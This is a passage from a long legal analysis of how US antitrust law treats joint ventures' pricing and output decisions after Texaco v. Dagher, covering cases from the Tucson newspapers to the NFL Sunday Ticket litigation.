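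The date of the pricing agreement also mattered to Reinhardt. Witnesses put the decision either just before the ventures were formed or shortly afterward, and one described it as an operating requirement "right from the very start or near to the very start". Because the companies were seeking to win without a trial, the court had to read disputed evidence in the dealers' favor. Reinhardt therefore assumed that Texaco and Shell had settled on a single price before Equilon legally existed, which made it a decision by two competitors rather than one firm. He sent the case back for trial, though he thought the dealers had come close to proving their case.

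Judge Ferdinand Fernandez dissented because he thought the majority had overlooked who was selling the gasoline. Equilon owned the refineries and pipelines, dealt with the stations, and set the price. Shell no longer owned any of these facilities, yet on the majority's view Equilon might have to let Shell set the price of Equilon's own gasoline. Fernandez compared the resulting business to a manticore, a mythical animal with a man's head, a lion's body and a scorpion's tail. It could do everything that a real business does, except that setting a price would expose its owners to antitrust liability.

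He also distinguished *Citizen Publishing*. Each Tucson newspaper had kept control of its real product, the news, and stayed in the same business in the same city, and the newspapers themselves had set the rates. Texaco and Shell, he said, had left the business and handed all of it to the joint venture.

### The Supreme Court's five steps

In June 2005, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether it is illegal per se for "an economically integrated joint venture to set the selling price of its own products" (order granting review, *Texaco v. Dagher*, 2005).

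As SCOTUSblog's *Tomorrow's Argument in Texaco, Inc.v. Dagher et al* (2006) explained, the companies relied on *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), which held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary are one entity and cannot conspire with each other. If a joint venture is also one entity, Section 1 does not reach its pricing at all. As a fallback, the companies argued that the rule of reason should apply. The dealers replied that *Copperweld* was a narrow decision, that the companies had not raised it in the appeals court, and that *Citizen Publishing* controlled.

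The justices were not receptive to the dealers at the argument in January 2006. In the Los Angeles Times' *High Court Hears Fuel Pricing Case*, Chief Justice John Roberts is reported to have called their theory "a very artificial hook". Seven weeks later the Court reversed the Ninth Circuit. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for all eight justices who took part, and his reasoning went as follows:

1. Texaco and Shell did not compete with each other in the relevant market, the sale of gasoline to service stations in the western United States. They took part in that market only through Equilon.
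2. They shared Equilon's profits as investors, not as competitors. Thomas quoted the passage in *Maricopa* about people who pool their capital and share the risk of loss.
3. Equilon's pricing was therefore "little more than price setting by a single entity". Like any other firm, it had to be free to choose its prices, including one price for two brands.
4. The ancillary restraints doctrine did not apply. It governs the limits that a venture places on "nonventure activities", and the dealers were challenging Equilon's "core activity", the pricing of the goods it made and sold.
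5. Even if the doctrine did apply, the pricing policy was "clearly ancillary to the sale of its own products". Here Thomas quoted Fernandez, who had asked what could be more integral to a business than setting its prices.

Texaco and Shell had stopped competing in the West only because they had agreed to form Equilon, so the opening step can look circular. But the dealers could have challenged that agreement separately and did not. Once the combination was lawful, a later decision about prices could not end competition between the two companies, because they no longer competed there.

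Thomas supported the third step with a concession that the dealers' lawyer had apparently made at oral argument, that there would be no per se liability if Equilon had sold all its gasoline under a single brand. It was hard to explain why keeping both brands should be worse. Reinhardt had answered that the brands were distinct products with distinct customers, which is true, but they had the same owner. If a court had ordered Equilon to hire separate managers to price Shell and Texaco gasoline, both would still have been working for the same profits.

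The fourth step concerns who has to justify the price. Suppose the shared bakery sells each baker's old recipe under its old name and charges $5 for both loaves. Reinhardt would have required the owners to show that a single price was reasonably necessary to the bakery's legitimate aims. Under Thomas's approach, the owners need not justify it at the outset, and a customer who objects has to prove that it harms competition, which plaintiffs often fail to do.

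Reinhardt had thought it important when the companies agreed on the single price, but Thomas did not discuss the timing and described the price as Equilon's policy. The reasoning in the first two steps suggests that the timing doesn't matter, at least when the parents agree on the venture's future prices and not on their own prices in the meantime.

### How far the Court followed the government

The Solicitor General had supported the oil companies from the beginning, and in a May 2005 brief called the Ninth Circuit's decision so clearly wrong that the Court might wish to reverse it without full argument. The Justice Department also feared that if courts stretched the per se rule to cover ordinary joint ventures, judges might become reluctant to apply it to anyone, which could hurt the department's criminal cases against price fixers.

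The Court and the government agreed on the main points. The government argued that forming Equilon, not setting a single price, had ended the competition between Texaco and Shell. It also argued that the Ninth Circuit should not have used the ancillary restraints doctrine at all. Courts had applied that doctrine to rules limiting what a venture's members could do outside it, as when credit card networks stopped their member banks from issuing rival cards, and to rules about who could join. The government knew of no earlier case that had applied it to a venture's own conduct.

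The government's brief set a stricter test for treating Equilon as one firm. It analyzed the venture as a merger of the parents' western gasoline businesses, under four conditions from the now-withdrawn 2000 guidelines on competitor collaborations. The parents had to be competitors in the market, the venture had to integrate their operations in a way that increased efficiency, it had to end all competition between them in that market, and it could not be due to expire soon, which ordinarily meant within ten years. Equilon met all four. Thomas relied instead on pooled capital, shared risk and the parents' absence from the market, and he mentioned neither the guidelines nor a minimum duration. The opinion is therefore much more helpful than the brief to a venture with a five-year term.

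The government also took a position that the Court did not endorse. It thought that if the parents had agreed on the single price after Equilon began operating, *Copperweld* would rule out any Section 1 claim, because Texaco and Shell would then have been acting only as owners of one competitor. It asked the Court not to decide whether Section 1 applied to the facts before it, since the Ninth Circuit had assumed that the companies agreed earlier, while they were still separate.

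The government also described some ways a real venture could still break the law. Equilon, like any other firm, could not rig bids with Chevron. A venture that supplies its own parents might also help them run a cartel by overcharging them. If two bakers jointly own the only flour mill in town and have it double the price of flour, both will charge more for bread without ever discussing bread, and their extra payments will come back to them as profits from the mill. Equilon did not supply its parents in this way, so the courts did not have to decide how to treat such a case.

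### Three footnotes

Thomas limited the decision in three footnotes. In the first, the Court presumed that Equilon was a lawful joint venture. It noted that regulators had approved Equilon's formation and that nobody called it a sham. It repeated the companies' estimate of $800 million in annual savings but did not examine whether Equilon and Motiva had achieved them. The Court therefore said little about how to recognize a legitimate venture when the parties dispute it. Owners whose venture has no regulatory approval and a less obvious business purpose would have to defend its legitimacy before relying on the rest of *Dagher*.

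In the second footnote, the Court responded to the companies' argument from *Copperweld*. It said it did not need to decide whether Section 1 applies to joint ventures at all, because the dealers had made no claim under the rule of reason. If "single entity" in the main text meant that a venture and its owners were one entity for every purpose, a plaintiff could not use Section 1 even under the rule of reason. Yet in the sentence this footnote is attached to, Thomas wrote that the dealers should have challenged the single price under the rule of reason if it was anticompetitive. Under *Dagher*, then, a venture's pricing is not automatically illegal, but the Court did not decide whether it is immune from Section 1.

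The Court rejected the quick look in its third footnote, "for the same reasons" that it rejected the per se rule. The Ninth Circuit had not reached the question, and the Court could have sent it back. The dealers had argued that the appeals court had in effect already taken a quick look by considering how far the ventures were integrated, what justified the single price, and what harm it did. The government replied that the dealers had offered nothing beyond the label "price fixing" to show why the price would obviously hurt customers. The dealers had no rule-of-reason claim, so losing on the quick look ended their case.

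The footnote doesn't settle when a quick look might apply to other joint venture decisions. Its reasoning depends on the same facts as the rest of the opinion, including that the parents had left the market. It also concerns charging one price for two brands, which a firm whose owners weren't rivals might easily do for its own convenience.

### What the Court left undecided

The opinion does not define "core activity", but it gives one example, the pricing of goods that the venture itself produces and sells. Werden reports that the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp read the Court as leaving the per se rule open to a large class of restraints, those that govern the parents' activity inside the venture but are not part of its core. Werden thinks Hovenkamp misread the opinion. He argues that owners necessarily decide what a venture makes, where it operates, whom it serves and what it charges.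 If the venture is legitimate, a plaintiff can challenge those decisions only as part of the venture as a whole, under the rule of reason. Werden's reading better fits the Court's contrast between a venture's own business and "nonventure activities", but the word "core" suggests that some activities inside the venture are not core.

*Citizen Publishing* makes the boundary harder to find. The Court did not overrule it or explain why the dealers were wrong to rely on it. Thomas cited it only as an example of the ancillary restraints doctrine, which implies that the Tucson newspapers had restricted nonventure activities. Werden doubts this, because selling advertising and subscriptions looks like the joint company's core business, and he concludes that *Citizen Publishing* is no longer good law. Under Fernandez's distinction, part of it may survive, since the newspapers had kept their newsrooms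 and continued to produce separate papers. Either way, owners who pool only their sales departments cannot be sure that a court would treat them as it treated Equilon's owners.

The Court also did not decide whether a venture's output gets the same treatment as its price. It had agreed to hear a question about selling prices, and the dealers did not base their claim on any agreement to refine less gasoline. The government had warned in its September brief that under the Ninth Circuit's approach, per se liability could reach many basic decisions about the scope of a venture's operations, because a plaintiff could describe almost any of them as an agreement to limit output. Thomas did not address this warning. He was writing about price when he said that a venture needs the discretion of "any other firm," though the statement would seem to cover quantity just as naturally.

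Finally, the Court did not say what happens when the parents still compete with the venture or with each other in its market. The first step of its reasoning relies on Texaco and Shell having left the western gasoline business. If Texaco had kept two refineries in California and gone on selling gasoline there, it would have known from an agreement on Equilon's price what a major competitor was going to charge, and it would have had a reason to keep that price high. The government's brief is slightly more favorable to such parents than the opinion. The government argued that owners need not justify a venture's own conduct as ancillary, "especially" when they do not separately participate in the market, which implies that owners who do participate might not have to either. AI developers who formed a joint lab while still training and selling their own models would need the Court to accept that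 broader position or find another reason to treat the lab's decisions as those of a single firm.

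## Where a venture's core activity ends

In *Dagher*, the Supreme Court distinguished a legitimate venture's "core activity", which includes pricing its own goods, from "nonventure activities", which include what its owners sell outside it. To keep a court from condemning a restraint automatically, the owners have to justify limits on their outside sales, but not the prices of the venture's own goods.

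Real agreements are hard to sort this way. Parents may keep making the goods the venture sells, or supply it with goods they could have sold elsewhere. They may also agree to hold back their own products while the venture's product is new. Courts have faced all of these arrangements, but mostly before *Dagher*, so classifying the older cases takes some reconstruction.

### Newspapers that shared everything except the news

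The *Dagher* plaintiffs' best precedent was *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969). In the years before 1940, the Star, a Tucson newspaper, made an average profit of about $25,800 a year, while its rival, the Citizen, lost about $23,600. The two papers moved their production and distribution equipment into a joint company in 1940. By 1964, their combined annual pre-tax profit had risen from $27,531 to more than $1.7 million.

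The Supreme Court objected to the joint rates and also to the fixed split of profits, which gave each newspaper less reason to compete for readers and advertisers. It treated the newspapers' promise not to compete in the county as a division of markets. The trial court had ordered the newspapers to remove all three provisions but had not forbidden every form of joint operation.

The joint rates fall outside the venture's core activity only if, as Judge Fernandez thought, the real product was the news that each parent still produced. On that view, the Tucson papers were competing products that shared distribution and sales, and setting their rates jointly was price fixing.

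In its *Dagher* brief, the U.S. Department of Justice offered another explanation, that the Court had never accepted that the two newspapers could lawfully combine. When the Citizen's shareholders bought the Star in 1965, the courts held that purchase unlawful too. The dealers in *Dagher*, by contrast, did not dispute that Texaco and Shell could combine. The Department's explanation seems safer because it doesn't require a court to decide whether a newspaper's product is its news or its advertising space. It also suggests that the only two sellers in a town can't make joint pricing lawful by integrating further, because a court that would block their merger is unlikely to let them set prices together through a joint company.

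### Films that the studios withheld from HBO

By 1980 the cable network HBO had almost 6 million subscribers, or 69 percent of the pay-cable market, and the Hollywood studios thought it kept too much of the money their films earned. Columbia, Universal, Paramount and Twentieth Century-Fox formed a competing network called Premiere, with Getty Oil as the main financial backer. The Justice Department sued before Premiere went on the air.

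In *United States v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1980), Judge Goettel examined two provisions of the studios' agreement. One replaced bargaining over each film's price with a formula. It valued the contributed films at an average of $1 million each and divided the total among them according to their theater earnings, with a minimum of $250,000 and a maximum of $4 million per film. In a group of 40 films, one that had earned 3 percent of the group's theater revenue would be valued at $1.2 million.

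The other provision let Premiere show these films for nine months before any competing satellite network could. It would have covered about 39 to 45 films in 1981. The four studios supplied a third of the films on the existing networks but received about half of what the networks paid for films, because they made so many of the hits.

Goettel thought the nine-month window was probably illegal per se as a group boycott, an agreement among competitors to refuse to deal with someone. He found the formula harder to classify, since it set a price between the studios and their own venture, but he expected the government to win under the rule of reason as well. He issued a preliminary injunction against Premiere on December 31, 1980, two days before it was due to start, so these conclusions were predictions of how a trial would end.

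The studios argued that the window was ancillary to a legitimate venture. Goettel replied that the restraints were "hardly ancillary" and appeared to be "the heart of the joint venture and its reason for being". After *Dagher*, a defendant might use this description to argue that the heart of a venture must be its core activity.

That argument would confuse what the owners wanted most with what the venture did. Premiere's business was showing films, and its own pricing decision was what to charge cable companies. Goettel worried about that price too, but he assessed it under the rule of reason, as *Dagher* would also require. The window limited what four studios could do with their own films, which they would otherwise have sold to HBO and the other networks. Nobody disputed that the studios would have refused to join without the window, but that does not make the window part of Premiere's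 business.

### Old albums and a new one

PolyGram and Warner restrained products that were more plainly outside their venture. PolyGram distributed the album of a 1990 concert by the Three Tenors, a trio of opera singers, and Warner distributed the album of their 1994 concert. In late 1997 the companies agreed to distribute the 1998 concert album together and share the profit or loss equally. Their contract left each free to sell its older album however it liked.

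The two companies then began to worry that customers would buy the older albums instead of the new one, especially when they learned that the new concert would repeat much of the same music. They agreed not to discount or advertise the older albums for about ten weeks around the new release. Both companies later disowned the agreement in writing, but their executives privately assured each other that they would keep it.

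The FTC held the agreement unlawful, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld its order. In *Polygram Holding, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2005), Chief Judge Ginsburg wrote that the agreement was so likely to harm consumers that the FTC could presume it unlawful unless PolyGram gave a plausible justification. PolyGram said the agreement prevented free riding. It argued that advertisements for the new album might persuade someone to buy a cheaper old one, so each company would have less reason to promote the new album if the other was discounting an old one.

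Ginsburg thought this had some force at first glance but rejected it because the "free riding" was competition from albums outside the venture. He borrowed an example from the FTC, in which General Motors develops a new sport utility vehicle with a competitor. The new model might well be more profitable if the two companies stopped discounting their existing models, but that would not entitle them to agree to stop.

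Ginsburg wrote that the moratorium looked "suspiciously like a naked price fixing agreement", but he did not hold it illegal per se. A court can therefore still consider a defense of a restraint outside the venture's core, although it considered PolyGram's only briefly and rejected it.

A commentary published by Mondaq (2005) suggests that the FTC would have had a harder case if the original venture had included all three albums. The price of the older albums would then have been the venture's own price. But PolyGram would have had to share the profits from one of the best-selling classical albums ever made. Parent companies can enlarge a venture's core activity by contributing more to it, but unlike a promise about prices, this requires them to share the profits from what they contribute.

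### Baseball logos and a single seller

The clubs of Major League Baseball jointly own Major League Baseball Properties, which licenses their names and logos. Since 1987, almost any product sold at retail with a club's logo has needed a license from this company, even if the club sells it in its own stadium. The clubs share the profits equally. Salvino, which made bean-filled toy bears called Bammers, sold some with the Arizona Diamondbacks' logo without a license. When the company objected, Salvino sued, arguing that the clubs had fixed prices and restricted output.

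In *Major League Baseball Properties, Inc. v. Salvino, Inc.* (2008), the Second Circuit rejected both the per se rule and the quick look. Judge Kearse found no agreement to issue fewer licenses. The clubs had only changed who issued them, and the number of licensees had risen from 100 to 250 in less than two years. She also described the equal split as an agreement to share profits, not an agreement on price. Salvino had no evidence of harm to competition, so it lost under the rule of reason.

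Then-Judge Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought that the clubs had clearly agreed on price, because they had promised not to compete in selling licenses and had let one seller set the fee. If that were merely profit sharing, she wrote, any two competitors could make a joint venture the exclusive seller of their products and charge a monopoly price without explicitly agreeing on it.

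She used an example to show why the fee mattered. Suppose a team cap costs $10 to make, one fan would pay $15 for it, and another would pay $12. With a license fee of 20 percent of the selling price, the cap sells for $12.50, so only one fan buys it and the club earns $2.50. If the club could lower its own fee to 15 percent, the price would fall to $11.76, both fans would buy caps, and the club would earn about $3.50.

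Sotomayor then asked whether the exclusivity and profit-sharing clauses were reasonably necessary to the company's legitimate work. The company offered buyers one place to get licenses for several clubs and made policing counterfeits cheaper. Without the clauses, some clubs could have profited from promotion that others paid for. Salvino's own economist could not say whether removing the clauses would lead to more licenses or fewer. She concluded that the clauses were ancillary and that the rule of reason applied.

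Her analysis seems to fit the facts better than the majority's, because the clubs still owned their trademarks and the exclusivity clause stopped them from licensing them themselves. The clause therefore limited the parents' own business as well as governing the venture's. Preventing free riding was a good reason for the restraint here but not in *PolyGram*, because the baseball clause covered the same logos that the venture licensed, while the albums that PolyGram and Warner held back had never been part of their venture.

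*American Needle v. National Football League* (2010) concerned a similar company, owned by football teams, that had given one manufacturer an exclusive license to make caps with team logos. The league argued that its teams were a single entity when they licensed their trademarks, so Section 1 did not apply. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and quoted Sotomayor's warning about joint sellers. Each team owned its own trademarks and could have competed to license them, so a decision by their joint company was still an agreement among separate businesses. Owners with separate interests in what their venture sells therefore can't use *Dagher*'s "single entity" language to escape Section 1 altogether. But the Court left *Dagher*'s holding in place, so a legitimate venture's pricing is still not illegal per se.

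### Hospitals that shut out a rival

The most detailed attempt to define core activity after *Dagher* came in a case from Dayton, Ohio. Four hospitals there had combined some of their functions in a network called Premier Health Partners, which had more than 55 percent of the area's inpatient surgery. In 2006 a group of doctors opened a competing hospital, the Medical Center at Elizabeth Place. The new hospital alleged that Premier pressured insurers to exclude it from their networks and punished doctors who worked with it. Like the gasoline dealers, it relied entirely on the per se rule.

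The trial judge ruled that the Premier hospitals were one entity and so could not conspire. In *Medical Center at Elizabeth Place, LLC v. Atrium Health System* (2016), a divided Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in an opinion by Judge Merritt. According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *The Sixth Circuit Finds That Section One of the Sherman Act Applies*, the court found that the hospitals still functioned "more or less as independent and competing hospitals". Mintz's *Sixth Circuit Finds Possibility of Conspiracy Among Hospital Network Members* (2016) explained that the majority looked at how the hospitals had behaved, while the dissenting judge relied on their written agreement. Owners who sign a contract to integrate but carry on as before may therefore still be treated as separate entities.

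The case returned to the Sixth Circuit three years later as *Med. Ctr. at Elizabeth Place, LLC v. Atrium Health Sys.* (2019). Judge Batchelder divided a venture's restraints into core, ancillary and naked, and wrote that only naked restraints are illegal per se. The hospitals' contracts included "panel limitations", which restricted which other hospitals an insurer could include in its network. The hospitals argued that these terms were core. The terms affected what insurers paid, and *Dagher* had treated pricing as core.

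Batchelder rejected this argument. She defined core activity as activity "integral to the running" of the venture, and Premier had kept operating after it dropped the panel limitations.

Her conclusion seems right, but her test is doubtful. The Supreme Court quoted the phrase from Fernandez's dissent to support its fallback argument that Equilon's price was ancillary, not to define core activity. If a decision is core only when the venture could not survive without it, the single price in *Dagher* was not core either, because Equilon could have kept operating with separate prices for Shell and Texaco gasoline. It would be better to ask whether any business has to make that kind of decision about its own product. Every seller has to set a price, but sellers don't have to restrict their customers' dealings with rivals.

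The hospitals still won, because the court held that the restraints were ancillary. Jones Day (2019) reported that the court required only "a plausible way" in which they contributed to the venture's efficiency. An earlier trial judge had wanted evidence from the hospitals that their joint contracting served an efficient purpose and required the restraints. McDermott (2019) noted that the appeals court split two to one, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Whether a restraint is core matters less to owners where courts accept any plausible connection than where they demand proof that the restraint was reasonably necessary.

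### Three ways to read "core"

On the broadest reading, a venture's core activity includes every decision about its own product. This is close to Werden's view, and a court that followed him would mainly ask whose product the restraint covered. Gasoline was Equilon's own product, whereas the 1990 album belonged to PolyGram rather than to its joint venture. Under Werden's approach, the panel limitations would probably also count as core activity, since they were terms on which Premier sold its own services.

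The Sixth Circuit read the term more narrowly, so a decision about the venture's own contracts could still be non-core. Hovenkamp's reading, as Werden reports it, also allows for such decisions. Hovenkamp and Werden seem to disagree less about restraints outside the venture. The Justice Department's brief quotes Hovenkamp's warning that a venture may become "an excuse for price fixing" in its parents' other business, and Werden would not protect such price fixing either.

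*Dagher* can also be read as protecting only decisions in a market the parents have left, since the Court's reasoning began with their exit. The Justice Department used the same point to distinguish *Freeman v. San Diego Association of Realtors* (2003), in which the Ninth Circuit had held an agreement per se illegal. The partners in *Freeman* had remained competitors, and their agreement restrained competition among them.

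Suppose the shared bakery charges $5 for a loaf while both owners still sell bread in their old shops. If core activity means the venture's own product, the price is core. It is not core if the owners must also have left the market, because they may have chosen $5 to keep the new bakery from undercutting their shops. The product-based reading is easier to apply and closer to the Court's phrase "the very goods produced and sold by Equilon". Owners who stay in the market would still be unwise to rely on it, and should expect to have to show at least that the venture's price is ancillary.

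### Promises not to compete with the venture

Parent companies that leave a market usually promise not to re-enter it. This promise is the hardest restraint to classify. It limits what the parents do outside the venture, so it is not core activity. But it also helps make the venture their only business in that market, which is the fact the Court relied on in *Dagher*. If a court struck the promise down, the parents would be potential competitors again, which would weaken their claim that the venture's price was a single firm's price.

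Courts have long accepted some promises not to compete. In the standard case, the seller of a business agrees not to open a competing one next door, because otherwise the buyer might be paying for customers who will soon leave. Sotomayor quoted a similar example from the Seventh Circuit, in which an employer gives a new salesman its customer lists and he promises not to compete with it, so the employer can trust him with more responsibility. The bakers who shared their recipes would want the same protection from each other.

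The scope of the promise should therefore match the venture's business. The Justice Department cited a case about truck-leasing companies that had agreed to repair each other's trucks. They also restricted where they could compete for leasing customers, and they had to show that this restriction was reasonably necessary to the repair arrangement. The Three Tenors venture included a promise that fit its business better. According to the law firm WilmerHale, the original contract barred PolyGram and Warner from producing another Three Tenors album for at least four years. The FTC described the venture as "otherwise legal" and challenged only the much shorter moratorium on the older albums. This did not amount to approval of the four-year promise, but it is easier to see why someone investing in a new recording would ask for it.

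The date matters because a promise made at the outset may persuade the parents to invest. PolyGram and Warner could not easily argue this about their moratorium, since they had already committed to a contract that left the older albums unrestricted. The FTC also found that the moratorium had not affected how much they promoted the new album. A promise made when a venture ends is even harder to defend. Sotomayor cited a case in which lawyers dissolving their partnership divided up the territories where they could advertise, and the court held the agreement per se illegal. But making a promise at the outset does not guarantee that it is lawful. The Tucson newspapers' promise was struck down even though it was part of their original 1940 agreement.

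The date of an agreement matters less when it concerns the venture's own prices, because owners who have lawfully stopped competing can change those prices every week without ending any more competition between them. But if they agree in the venture's fifth year to close businesses they had kept outside it, they end competition that had continued until then.

In his *Citizen Publishing* concurrence, Justice John Marshall Harlan thought the Court should have judged the extension of the newspapers' agreement rather than the original deal. The agreement was due to run for 25 years, but in 1953 the newspapers extended it to 1990. Harlan focused on the extension because, without it, they would have become full competitors again in 1965. The newspapers had argued that the Citizen was failing in 1940, but by 1953 both had been profitable every year since the agreement began. Harlan wrote only for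 himself, and about a defense for failing companies, but his reasoning would also apply to any parent companies that renew a promise after the risks that first justified it have passed.

A shorter promise isn't always safer. If the parents will be rivals again in two years, a court may doubt that they have really merged their businesses and suspect that they have only paused competition. A promise that lasts for decades looks more like part of a merger, but the parents must then defend the loss of competition as they would in a merger.

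Texaco and Shell had few of these problems. They had transferred all their American refining and marketing assets to the ventures, so they could not have quickly resumed competing even without a promise not to compete. The FTC had already reviewed the lost competition as it would in a merger, and nobody suggested that the single price had affected the price of anything Texaco or Shell still sold separately.

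The songwriters in *BMI* escaped the per se rule for almost the opposite reason: they could still sell their songs on their own. Parents face the most legal risk when they stay in the market but agree to hold back there, as the film studios did. AI developers would be in much the same position if they kept their own labs and promised one another not to train large models in them.

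## Whether the rule for prices also covers producing less or nothing

The Supreme Court did not decide in *Dagher*, and has not decided since, whether a legitimate venture may choose its quantity as freely as its price. The case for treating quantity like price is strong when a venture makes somewhat less of a product it still sells, and weakens as output approaches zero.

### A price is also a quantity

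A firm that sets its price also determines how much it can sell, just as the two rival bakeries could raise their price by baking less. If the shared bakery's owners may lawfully choose to charge $5 a loaf, they may in effect choose how much bread to sell. A court that allowed the price but condemned per se the quantity that sells at that price would be treating the same decision differently because the owners stated it in loaves instead of dollars.

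Courts already rely on this equivalence when they condemn cartels that restrict output without setting a price. It would be odd to accept it only when it hurts defendants. When Equilon raised its prices, it presumably sold less gasoline than it would have at the old ones. None of the justices suggested that the dealers could have won by challenging the reduction in output instead.

Choosing how much to produce also seems to be a core activity in the sense that best fits *Dagher*, which is a decision any business has to make about its own product. Somebody at the bakery has to decide each morning how much dough to mix. The owners could hardly run the business if they were automatically liable whenever that amount was less than the day before.

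The equivalence is not perfect, because some decisions about quantity are much harder to undo than decisions about price. The bakery can lower its price next week if customers stay away. If it sells its oven and the owners change their minds the next day, it still can't bake bread until it buys another oven.

### A venture with nothing to sell

The argument against extending the rule to producing less or nothing is that the Court was lenient in *BMI* and *Dagher* because the joint price was a step in bringing something to customers. A venture that makes nothing has no goods to price, so its owners can't say their agreement was part of selling anything.

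Taken literally, this argument would condemn legitimate ventures. A research venture may sell nothing for years. Two drug companies may stop developing a joint drug because it makes patients ill, and two bakers may close a shared bakery because it loses money. Few people would want a court to treat either pair as a cartel, so the absence of a product can't by itself show that a venture is one.

A better version of the argument depends on where the owners' profit comes from. Suppose the two bakers' old shops already bake all they can, 850 loaves a day between them, and the shared bakery adds 150. The town gets 1,000 loaves at $4 each, and since each loaf costs $2 to make, the shared bakery earns $300 a day. If the owners close it, the price rises to $5. They lose the $300 but earn an extra $850 from their old shops, so they come out $550 a day ahead. An owner with no other shop would keep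 the bakery open, because closing it would only lose the $300.

Owners can have the same motive for raising the shared bakery's price as for trimming its output. A venture that still sells something may gain from the higher price, so either decision could make sense for the venture alone. A venture that sells nothing can't gain this way. If it wasn't losing money and its owners profit from closing it, the profit has to come from somewhere else, and a court would want to know what else they own.

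### A cap on Bulls games

A court came closest to endorsing the argument from price to quantity in a dispute over televised Chicago Bulls games. The Bulls wanted to show many of their games on WGN, a "superstation" (a local station that cable systems carried across the country). The National Basketball Association (NBA), whose members are the separately owned teams, limited how many games each team could show on superstations. When the league cut the limit from 25 to 20, the Bulls and WGN sued. In *Chicago Pro. Sports v. National Basketball Ass'n* (N.D. Ill. 1991), the trial judge described the league as a joint venture but held that the cut was an unreasonable restraint of trade.

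The appeals court affirmed in 1992 after a quick look. The trial judge then held a nine-week trial and allowed the Bulls 30 games a year on WGN. By the next appeal the Bulls wanted 41, and the league wanted to limit them to 15 or 20.

In the Seventh Circuit's *Chicago Professional Sports Limited Partnership v. National Basketball Association* (1996), Judge Frank Easterbrook set aside the judgment for the Bulls. He wrote that people who cooperate inside an organization "may control what they make and how they sell it." He compared the league's cap to the release schedule of *Star Trek*, whose producers may release two episodes a week and license them exclusively, even though viewers in a given city then get fewer showings.

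The league argued that it was a single entity and that Section 1 therefore did not apply. Easterbrook left that question to the trial court, but concluded that the NBA was closer to one firm than to a group of independent firms when it sold broadcasts, so quick-look review was not enough. The Bulls would have to prove that the league had market power and had used it to hurt consumers. In the meantime, they had to comply with the cap.

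In the same opinion, Easterbrook treated a price more leniently than the cap. The league charged about $138,000 for each Bulls game on WGN, and the trial judge had reduced that fee to $39,400. Easterbrook thought the fee had no antitrust significance because the Bulls and WGN planned to show just as many games even if they had to pay it. "The core question in antitrust is output," he wrote, and a high price is not itself a violation. A judge who takes this view has less reason to worry about a venture's price than about a cut in what it sells, though Easterbrook still gave the cap a full hearing.

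Judge Richard Cudahy agreed that the quick look was wrong here but distrusted the comparison with a single firm. He pointed out that a joint venture can harm competition in two ways. It may have market power over its own product, as any large firm might. Its owners may also compete elsewhere, which can distort how they run the venture or tempt them to use it as a "smoke-screen" for other deals. The bakers who close their shared bakery to help their old shops illustrate the distortion.

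Cudahy thought the problem could arise even among owners with no other business. An NBA team kept a larger share of the money from its own games, so the other teams might vote for rules that helped themselves at the league's expense. He compared the teams to salespeople who vote on one another's bonuses. Texaco and Shell had avoided this problem by splitting Equilon's profits in a fixed ratio, whichever brand earned them.

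The decision offers only limited support to a venture that wants to restrict its output. The Seventh Circuit did not hold the cap lawful. The NBA was also limiting just one way of distributing its games. The teams played as many as before, and the league's contract with NBC let each team televise all 82 of its regular-season games locally or on cable, except those that NBC showed. Easterbrook wrote ten years before *Dagher* and fourteen before *American Needle*, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat football teams as one entity when they licensed their logos, so his leaning toward the single-firm view carries less weight now. *American Needle* is more consistent with his insistence on a full inquiry, since the Court also expected the rule of reason to apply.

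### Sunday Ticket and what counts as output

The National Football League (NFL) has had less success with a similar arrangement. In the 1950s each team sold its own television rights. When the league tried to sell them as a package in 1961, a federal judge blocked the contract because it would have ended competition among the teams. Congress then passed the Sports Broadcasting Act, which lets professional leagues sell rights jointly to free television. Courts have held that the Act does not cover sales to satellite and cable services that charge viewers.

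Sunday Ticket was such a service. The 32 teams pooled their telecast rights through the league. Between them, CBS and Fox made one telecast of each Sunday-afternoon game and showed some games free in each area. From 1994 the satellite company DirecTV had the exclusive right to sell the full set. A Seattle fan living in Los Angeles who wanted every Seattle game had to buy all the other teams' games too. In 2015 subscribers began to sue, arguing that without the pooling agreement the teams would have offered competing telecasts on various channels.

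The parties in the Sunday Ticket case disagreed about whether to measure output in games or in telecasts. According to *Federal judge overturns $4.7 billion jury verdict in Sunday Ticket lawsuit*, the first trial judge dismissed the case in 2017 because Sunday Ticket did not reduce the output of NFL games. Every game was on television somewhere. The subscribers were counting separate telecasts, and each game had only one.

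The Ninth Circuit let the subscribers' suit continue in *In re National Football League's Sunday Ticket Antitrust Litigation* (2019), holding that they had stated a claim under the rule of reason. Judge Sandra Ikuta's opinion relied on *Board of Regents*, the college football case. She noted that after the Supreme Court struck down the colleges' limits, broadcasters paid about half as much in total for more games. She also accepted that the subscribers had plausibly alleged a "naked restraint" on output.

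The league asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. In its reply brief, the NFL (2020) said that the appeals courts disagreed about how much a plaintiff must prove when challenging "the core activities of a joint venture", and that the Ninth Circuit had let the subscribers skip most of the rule of reason. The Court declined to hear the case, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that antitrust law probably doesn't require NFL teams to compete with one another over television rights (Mayer Brown, 2020). He wrote only for himself, but no other statement by a current justice is as encouraging to owners who want to limit their venture's output.

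A jury awarded the subscribers $4.7 billion in June 2024, which trebling would have raised to about $14.1 billion. Judge Philip Gutierrez overturned the verdict on 1 August, after deciding that he should not have let the subscribers' economists testify. Bloomberg Law's *NFL Sunday Ticket Subscribers Appeal $4.7 Billion Verdict Loss* (2024) reported that the subscribers appealed at the end of August.

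On 30 October 2026, in *In re National Football League's "Sunday Ticket" Antitrust Litigation* (2026), the Ninth Circuit restored the jury's finding of liability but ordered a new trial on damages. It held that Gutierrez should not have excluded the economists' evidence merely because the league could challenge it, though he was right that the jury had miscalculated. Claims Journal's *NFL Faces New Antitrust Damages Fight in Sunday Ticket Case* (2026) reports that the panel wrote that the jury should decide how comparable college and professional football telecasts are, and how fans would have got out-of-market games without the league's agreements. Either side may still ask a larger panel or the Supreme Court to review the decision.

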